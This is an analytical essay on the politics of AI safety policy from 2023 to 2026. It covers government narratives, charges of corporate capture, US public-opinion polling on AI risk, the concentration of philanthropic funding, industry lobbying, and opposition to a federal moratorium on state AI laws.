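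*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines how stories about AI limit the policies that governments consider. It compares three manifestos: one by a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity, one by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster progress, and one by DAIR, an institute concerned with present harms. The paper argues that people who fear extinction favour centralised control, that accelerationists reject regulation, and that some critical scholars think reform is futile. But it analyses texts, not government decisions. The extinction manifesto dates from 2025 and Andreessen's from October 2023, so neither could have influenced Sunak in spring 2023.

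In 2023, the measures governments chose matched the way their leaders described AI risk. Sunak spoke of dangerous capabilities and created a body to test for them. Harris, speaking during the Bletchley Park summit, asked for attention to the "full spectrum of AI risk", including harms to individuals and communities, and Biden's order was similarly broad. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, thought it was clever politics for the US to combine these risks under "safety", but feared that even this wider use of the word would steer reformers towards audits and reporting, and away from tackling surveillance and the declining power of workers. The leaders may, however, have chosen their measures first and then found language to suit them.

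### The charge of corporate capture

Many critics thought that the companies gained most from the focus on safety. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (November 2023) argued that licences for frontier models would help large companies keep their products secret while doing little to prevent harm. It also accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was "essential", Altman was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. The date fits SB 1047, a Californian bill that OpenAI opposed in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. That position is consistent with Altman's testimony, but it was also convenient for OpenAI because Congress had passed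 no such rules.

Other critics blamed a philanthropic network. *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaign group The Citizens, warned of private interests and of effective altruists on Hogarth's team. AlgoSoc relayed Politico's reports that billionaire-backed fellows had promoted concern about existential risk inside the British and American governments. By 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was attacking a "doomer industrial complex" from the right. Open Philanthropy, a large donor in the field, replied in Fortune (2025) that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work".

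Defenders of the summit replied that its agenda was wider than the critics claimed. Clifford told a House of Commons committee that the organisers counted bias, discrimination and electoral interference as "dimensions of safety". A commentator for GZERO Media had heard the same worry about effective altruism before the summit, but found that the programme gave "a lot of room" to present-day harms. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, the former cybersecurity chief Ciaran Martin argued that the summit had moved the world forward despite the "carping". These replies address the breadth of the agenda better than they address AlgoSoc's complaint that the guest list left out groups AI systems were already harming.

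TIME's account of 24 May is better evidence against the claim that companies planted the subject, because it describes Sunak raising the risks and surprising the executives. It doesn't rule out earlier influence, since Altman had met him in 2022. The companies' power is much easier to see in the later dealings over model access, where they had at least as much say as the government over the terms. British officials asked for the models' weights, the companies refused, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The officials believed that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning the argument. The companies did agree not to log the government's tests on their servers.

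Later careers have revived the charge. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak sought approval in 2025 for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. Clifford's job there, running relations with governments outside North America, became public on 2 September 2026. According to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials had agreed safeguards that would let Clifford remain chair of ARIA, but he decided four days later to resign. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that The Guardian described him as forced out by pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford called it his own decision. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* called such moves a "soft" corruption of public life and demanded a compulsory waiting period. Clifford's job in 2026 does not show why he gave particular advice in 2023,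 since people who believed that Anthropic took the dangers seriously might well end up working there. But the job does make his judgement of what companies should have to accept harder to treat as independent.

The claim that elites drove the surge is well supported for Britain but less so for the United States, where officials had a broader AI policy before the executives came to see them. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably determined when leaders in both countries acted. But in Britain, a handful of advisers, investors and executives, and an unusually receptive prime minister, had far more influence than those releases on the decision to make catastrophic risk the centre of the response. Almost everyone in these accounts of the British decision comes from business, research or government, and none of them describes voters demanding a taskforce.

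## Did the public care about AI risk in 2023, and does it now?

Most Americans in 2023 favoured action on AI when pollsters raised the subject. How much they cared is harder to say, because different kinds of question give very different answers. People asked whether they agree that AI is dangerous can easily say yes and never think of it again. If they have to rate AI against other issues on a list, they must at least compare them. An open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, picks up only what people already have in mind.

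### Out of 1,000 Americans in 2023

In July 2023 the polling company YouGov showed 1,001 American voters the extinction statement from May. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed with it.

Between 27 and 29 October, the three days before Biden signed his executive order, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults about 15 political priorities. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reported that regulating AI came 11th, below health care, immigration, gun reform and the war between Israel and Hamas. It was a top priority for 27% and important but less pressing for another 33%. Axios took this lack of urgency as a sign that Congress might put off decisions until after the 2024 election.

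Surveys found the least public concern about AI when they asked open-ended questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which draws on some 28 surveys from that year, reports that under 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue.

Out of 1,000 Americans in 2023, about 700 would have agreed that the risk of extinction from AI deserved global priority, 270 would have called regulating AI a top priority, and fewer than 10 would have named AI as the most important issue. These comparisons are rough, partly because one sample consisted of voters and another of all adults. The 270 were also not necessarily among the 700, since a person can urgently want rules on deepfakes without taking the risk of extinction seriously.

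Only the first of the three questions was about catastrophe. When Morning Consult asked people in their own words what worried them about AI, the main answers were jobs, misinformation and privacy. AI Impacts likewise found that losing control of AI was less on people's minds than deepfakes, automation or surveillance. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about possible causes of extinction, at least four worried more Americans than AI did. Most of the 270 were therefore probably not thinking about frontier AI risk.

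The polls also help show whether the public or its leaders moved first. Public support for regulation predates the surge. In a 2022 survey by MITRE and Harris, listed in a catalogue kept by AI Impacts, 82% of respondents said that AI should be regulated. Worry about AI rose later. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). On 3 April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

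That was seven weeks before Sunak first acknowledged an existential threat in public, so speeches by heads of government did not create the worry. The pause letter, published twelve days earlier, may have added to it. But a large majority had favoured regulation in 2022, and neither Washington nor London had introduced any. Public opinion in 2023 seems to have allowed governments to act more than it pushed them to, roughly as one would expect if the surge was elite-driven.

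### How sponsors and wording move the results

The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll on the extinction statement, is an advocacy group that favours caution. AI Impacts warns about this and says three other organisations behind the 2023 surveys (Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities) may also have agendas. The results it collected on slowing or pausing AI show that even honestly conducted polls can differ widely.

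| What pollsters asked Americans in 2023 | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up, slow down or keep about the same pace (Public First) | 33% | 11% |
| Slow down, or develop and deploy more quickly (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 12% |
| Go slowly, or speed up, after reading brief arguments (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 8% |
| Six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov, first result) | 58% | 23% |
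| Six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov, second result) | 56% | 20% |
| Six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov, third result) | 80% | 19% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research (AI Policy Institute) | 49% | 25% |

Public First offered people a middle option, to continue at about the same pace, and 39% took it. That probably explains much of the gap between its 33% and the AI Policy Institute's 72%. The three YouGov results on a six-month pause vary mostly because about a fifth to a quarter of people took neither side in the first two polls, while almost nobody did in the third. Among those who took a side, support was 72%, 74% and 81%.

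However, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did not get the answer it would have liked when it asked about a legally enforced pause. That question drew less support than any other question about a pause. People seem to like caution more than legal enforcement, or at least to be less sure about enforcement.

Answers to questions about extinction are especially sensitive to framing. According to AI Impacts, the median American put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 1% in one survey and at 15% in another that framed the question differently. Framing also explains a large recent gap. In March and April 2026, 45% of the 1,099 adult citizens YouGov (2026) surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Six months later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems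 "could potentially threaten human survival".

In the YouGov survey, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% gave no answer in the Quinnipiac poll. Excluding those who were unsure raises YouGov's 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap between the polls. Much of the rest may come from the wording, because it's easier to worry that something could threaten survival than that it will end the species. The Quinnipiac poll also followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, so some people may really have become more worried between the two polls.

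Another problem with asking how concerned people are is that someone can answer "very concerned" either because extinction seems likely to them or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. The answers are also inconsistent. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That figure should be well above the 45% for AI alone, since it also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Many people apparently make up an answer on the spot.

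Kestin and Soares compared several groups' answers to the same extinction statement and found that agreement varied by audience. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, compared with 70% of the voters a year earlier. Among 89 people who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard in March 2026 and answered surveys both before and after, agreement rose from 93% to 96%.

The speaker was Nate Soares, one of the two researchers and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. Of the 15 attendees who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. The researchers acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if an hour-long event can change newcomers' views that much, the 70% in the national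 poll probably included many people whose opinion was new and easily changed.

### Did support fall during the retreat?

Differences in wording matter less when a pollster repeats the same question. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare, but YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race throughout the period. It asked the question again on 20 November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, and YouGov (2024) and YouGov (2025) continued the series. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, a trade publication's summary of a YouGov survey.

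| When YouGov asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| Earlier survey in 2024 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The later surveys have margins of error of about four points, so the fall is too large to be chance, but a change in survey format may have contributed to it. YouGov asked its April 2023 question at the end of a short poll and the later ones in much longer surveys. By spring 2026, concern had returned almost to its April 2023 level.

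The timing does not fit the idea that governments lost interest in AI safety because the public did. Public concern fell during 2024, when Japan, South Korea, Canada and others were founding safety institutes. It had stopped falling by the time Trump revoked Biden's order, and it rose in the months after the Paris summit. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. That June, the American commerce secretary removed the word "safety" from his institute's name. Politicians may have been reacting late to the earlier dip, but a few points on a question about extinction seem an unlikely reason for such a large change of policy.

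Other repeated questions show a smaller dip or none. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. In surveys for Bentley University, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Fox News polls cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026. RealClearPolling calls this growing doubt, but a three-point difference between two polls could easily be noise.

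Pew's average stayed steady, but concern changed within age groups. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

These results give mixed support to the argument that little was lost. There was hardly any unprompted concern to lose, since fewer than one American in a hundred named AI as the most important issue even in 2023. But the results contradict any version of the argument in which the public got over a scare and moved on. Most of the worry people reported in 2023 was still being reported when governments changed course, though not necessarily by the same people. The retreat went against what Americans told pollsters they wanted.

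All these series are American, so they are much better evidence about Biden's and Trump's policies than about Sunak's. Answers to open-ended questions are especially hard to generalize from one country to another. When Gallup asked people in 107 countries in 2025 about their country's biggest problem, politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). An issue that competes with anger at politicians for Americans' attention might get more notice in Britain or Germany, or less if people there worry more about prices.

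### What Americans wanted in 2026

By 2026, polls by very different organisations found large majorities for regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by the progressive project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Among Republicans, the figure was 61%. YouGov's spring survey put overall support at 75%. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% against. When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

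The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

Opinion was less settled on a proposal then under debate in Washington for the federal government to block states from passing their own AI laws. When YouGov asked about it in the spring, 31% supported it, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure, compared with 11% who were unsure about regulation in general. A legislator who voted to block state laws would have gone against more people than they pleased, but far fewer than the three-quarters who wanted more regulation.

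AI also rose on people's lists of priorities. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, which 61% chose.

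Almost none of this concern appeared when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category "advancement of computers/technology" was at 1% in August and September 2026. An earlier release by Gallup (2026) covers January to July, when the category reached 1% only in April and rounded to less than that in the other months. So out of 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2026, about 860 would have supported independent safety standards, 210 would have put AI among five priorities for the government, and around ten would have named technology of any kind as a leading national problem.

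Gallup's category is a slightly imprecise measure of concern about AI. It covers all technology, so not all of the ten respondents meant AI, while someone who answers that machines are taking people's jobs might be counted under unemployment, which was also at 1% in September. Some people concerned about AI may also not have mentioned it, because 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living, and although Gallup accepts more than one answer, few people list a third or fourth problem.

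A better explanation for the low figure may be that most people do not expect AI to change their own lives much. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect them a lot. Nearly three-quarters said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work, hours or pay to AI. In Downs's account, attention to a problem depends partly on how many people suffer from it directly, and few Americans reported direct harm from AI.

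Worries about work grew most clearly. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But people worried less about their own household than about the country. When YouGov (2026) asked in May about the jobs that people and their families depend on, about half were slightly worried or not worried at all. RealClearPolling describes another poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% chose job losses.

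The public was less worried about extinction than about the other possible results of AI that YouGov asked about in the spring. Only 18% of people were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, and 45% about jobs. Even the least worrying of the 15 other results, the reinforcement of social biases, had 37% very concerned. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

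In Navigator's October poll, 44% of respondents chose safety and security as one of their top two concerns, more than chose any other. But that option covered cyberattacks and scams as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so we can't tell from the poll how many people were thinking of catastrophe.

### Can an issue that 1% of people name affect elections?

Leicht relied on unprompted answers, which are a doubtful guide to elections. In Gallup's September 2026 results, 1% of respondents named abortion as the worst problem and less than 1% named guns, but few American politicians would conclude that they can change sides on either issue without consequences. A voter can name inflation and still refuse to vote for a candidate who disagrees with them about guns.

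A few voters can also matter in a close race. If ten voters in 1,000 switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by twenty votes, or two percentage points. They need not be the same ten who name technology to Gallup. The effect on an election depends on how many people would change their vote because of AI, which neither agreement with a statement nor a place on a list of priorities measures directly.

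AI could have this effect only if voters saw a difference between the candidates, and in 2026 most did not see one between the parties. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Views of Trump also influenced many votes. According to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026), 64% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote for or against him. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 81% were voting against him, and a Democratic candidate would probably not have lost many of those votes by ignoring frontier AI.

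Democratic and Republican supporters may be moving apart on AI. AI Impacts found in 2023 that they supported regulation at similar rates. In Navigator's October 2026 poll the gap was 13 points, and in the AP-NORC poll 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found an even wider gap in a September survey, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. The pollsters asked different questions, so these results do not prove a trend. If there is one, candidates are more likely to differ on AI, because Democrats would have more reason to campaign on it and Republicans would have less to fear from their own voters.

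Politicians respond to what they believe voters care about, which may not be what voters tell pollsters. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answer. Their estimate for AI was reasonable at the time, when Navigator's most recent published figure was 7% on a more generous question. Six months later Navigator's figure had tripled, so any office still relying on its spring assumptions would have underestimated how many constituents wanted Congress to deal with AI.

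## Did AI safety policy work depend on a few donors?

Most of the philanthropic money for work on frontier AI risk in 2023 came from two fortunes. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published grants for AI safety totaled about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. Neither figure separates policy work from technical research, so grants to particular policy groups better show who funded efforts to influence governments.

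Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, lists several of these grants. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Since 2019, it had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million, almost all of the centre's funding. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement a few months later. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most of the well-funded new AI think tanks in Washington had links to effective altruism.

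The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had a different patron, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it a large holding of the joke cryptocurrency shiba inu. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), he expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for the coins, but it got roughly $500 million. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, up from less than $500,000 the year before, and a $124 million loss on asset sales.

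Little of this money was still in the institute's own accounts by the time of the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* shows that it granted $372.7 million to other charities in 2022, lost $151 million on investments and ended the year with $11.6 million. It spent $16.3 million in 2023 and $46.2 million in 2025. The institute's *Financial Statements* shows that one donor supplied 99% of its 2025 revenue. Nearly all of that revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute says in *Finances* that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so the 2025 money probably came from the 2021 gift too. It also says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from governments or AI companies.

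Governments and companies also paid for some work, most of it technical. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce, which was more than Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave that year, though it was a budget and not a year's spending. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI safety fund of just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several cybersecurity projects but nothing resembling a campaign for legislation.

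Philanthropic funding has since grown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people). The definition doesn't mention policy, so funding for policy work may have grown much less.

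### How concentrated is the money?

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest donor's share, but it ignores how the rest is divided. The largest share is 50% in a field where two donors each give half the money, and also in one where a single donor gives half and fifty others give 1% each. The first field is much more exposed if a second donor leaves.

The Herfindahl index reflects this difference. It is the sum of the squares of the donors' shares, with each share written as a fraction. The first imaginary field scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the second scores 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255. A field with a single donor scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score.

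The table below lists 2025 amounts for the main private funders, taken from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide for people seeking grants. For Coefficient, the table uses the funder's own figure of $351 million instead of the bulletin's estimate of $400 million.

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | 69.5% | 0.483 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11.9% | 0.014 |
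| SFF | $35M | 6.9% | 0.005 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5.9% | 0.004 |
| Four smaller funders, squared separately | $29M | 5.7% | 0.001 |
| Total | $505M | 100% | 0.507 |

The index of 0.51 is about what two equal donors would produce. American antitrust authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18. The bulletin's projections imply an index of 0.37 in 2026, equivalent to 2.7 equal donors. Much of the drop would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and may give $250 million. AI safety funding would then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on OpenAI's value.

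These numbers are rough. Some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice. For two of the smaller funders, the bulletin gives only one annual figure, which is used here for both years. The bulletin also leaves out governments, companies' own safety teams and the Future of Life Institute. Adding everything the institute spent in 2025 would reduce Coefficient's share from 70% to 64%.

A wider definition of the field could change Coefficient Giving's share of funding more. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. Even so, the article calls the funding from Coefficient and its main partner a "concentrated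 share" of the total. In policy work, dependence is clearest in individual organisations such as CSET and the Future of Life Institute, each of which got nearly all its money from one source.

### What happens when a large donor leaves?

AI safety lost one of its largest donors just before the surge. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many recipients of the fund's most recent grants had to return the money. SFF gave more in 2023, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies launched from the start of that year. Governments therefore took up AI safety while its advocates were still recovering from the loss of funding, which makes it less likely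 that a sudden increase in donations caused the surge.

Nuclear security also lost a major funder, but more slowly. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risks, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and it wound down its grants over the next few years. It went ahead even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made nuclear war a far more pressing worry. Its grantees had more time to look for other money than FTX's, who had almost none.

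A donor can stay when politicians lose interest, just as MacArthur left when public concern was rising. Coefficient more than doubled its AI commitments in 2025, the year in which Vance dismissed safety in Paris and Lutnick renamed the American institute. Coefficient was the surge's biggest private funder, so this counts against the premise that the people behind the surge had lost office or turned to other things. The field had also become less fragile in absolute terms. The other funders in the table gave $154 million in 2025, about twice what Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave in 2023. Losing Coefficient would have closed some organisations, but it probably would not have ended the field.

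Steady money did not bring political support, however, and reliance on one donor may have made such support harder to get. Coefficient argues that conservative groups benefit from identifiably conservative funders, and European groups from European ones. It also admits that some conservative groups that could do useful AI policy work may not suit Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. That gap was damaging once Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. Leicht adds that organisations built for an elite audience are hard to adapt for the public. A donor can fund such organisations for years even if politicians have no reason to fear them.

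### How does this compare with company lobbying?

Safety groups spend far less on lobbying than technology companies. A TIME article reposted by Espiritdescali counted 451 organisations that lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, 334 of them for the first time. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying across all subjects that year, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $80,000. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that corporations and their trade groups had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI. The $957 million total it cites covers everything these organisations lobbied on, so it greatly overstates spending on AI.

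Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* uses a narrower measure, the fees that outside lobbying firms earned from AI-related work. These came to almost $130 million in 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. The totals can overstate spending on AI lobbying, because a client's whole fee may count when AI was only one of several subjects, and understate it, because they leave out companies' in-house lobbyists. Not all of the money was spent opposing regulation. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

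Coefficient committed nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2025 as those firms earned from AI, but the two figures are hard to compare because most of Coefficient's money supports research and training, and American tax law limits how much charities can lobby. The companies spend far more on direct lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, spent $483,720 between December 2023 and early 2025, according to Legis1. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, about twelve times as much, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

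Lobbying totals also leave out a good deal of influence, because a chief executive whom heads of government want to meet doesn't need many lobbyists. *AI Lobby Expands* puts OpenAI's federal lobbying spending in 2023 at only $260,000, but Altman met leaders in both Washington and London that year.

Industry pressure had become more organised by 2024. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, which quotes reporting by Politico, describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had said in 2023 that frontier models "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Lobbyists may have influenced him, but his question was also reasonable, given that no catastrophe had yet occurred.

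The companies have spent much more since then. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026. Anthropic was lobbying on AI safety standards and had spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), so an advocate of stricter rules went too far in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Besides lobbying, AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

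### Did donors manufacture the issue?

Politico's 2023 investigation made the best-known case that donors had created Washington's concern about catastrophic risks from AI. It described a network of think tanks, researchers and donor-paid fellows in government pushing the risk of extinction up the agenda. Critics feared this would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and copyright. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also thought the licences some of these experts favoured would entrench the largest companies.

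Politico reported that in April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million grant, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed several policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Alstott said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it. RAND replied that the document was unfinished and that the grants had not influenced its recommendations.

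The critics also saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the 2017 grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine added that many of the policy experts Open Philanthropy funded did not share its fear of catastrophe, and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not smaller ones.

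That last argument holds for small companies that never build frontier models. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI would still need a licence, and would find the paperwork harder to afford. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", contrary to what the critics' theory predicts.

Open Philanthropy published its grants, so Fortune's (2023) description of the network's influence as covert fits Alstott's email better than the funding as a whole. Politico found that critics and supporters agreed the network had grown because Congress and federal agencies employed so few technical experts. Without donor-funded experts, officials might have relied more on company lobbyists.

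Donors paid for much of the AI safety policy work in 2023. The organisations behind both open letters had received millions from a single source, and Alstott could circulate a licensing proposal within weeks of GPT-4's release partly because donors had supported such work for years. But Open Philanthropy had been funding AI research since at least 2017 and CSET since 2019, years before heads of government took up extinction risk. Like Sunak's advisers, it seems to have influenced which dangers and remedies officials heard about more than it influenced when they took an interest.

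Critics now make a similar charge against Anthropic itself. Earle (2026) wrote in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that the company had helped to "seed a growing AI panic", and reported that some lawmakers suspected it of trying to shut out competitors. Anthropic would gain if new rules hurt its rivals more than they hurt it. But the public already wanted regulation before the 2023 surge, so Anthropic's campaign can't have created that wish.

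## Which organised groups defended frontier AI rules?

If AI safety rules have organised defenders, those groups should react when politicians try to abolish the rules. Few people outside the field protested in early 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris. But a few months later, unions, Republican governors, civil rights groups and evangelicals all fought a proposal in Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

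### Little protest in early 2025

Leicht saw few efforts at the time to protect the American safety institute or Biden's orders on AI. Even Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and often fought large technology companies, generally did not raise AI safety in interviews after leaving office. Most objections came from specialists, such as the Future of Life Institute.

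Leicht is one observer, and he wrote less than a month after the revocation. Democrats had just lost the White House and the Senate, and Trump had cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, so they had plenty else to protest. The revocation needed no vote, so there were no wavering senators to lobby, whereas a law to override the states had to get through Congress, which gave its opponents weeks to organise. Procedure therefore explains some of the difference between the two reactions. Still, a group that cared strongly about Biden's order could have attacked Trump for cancelling it, and Leicht mentions none that did.

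### Who defeated the moratorium?

In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's main budget bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. This was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, objected on behalf of 63 affiliates and 15 million workers.

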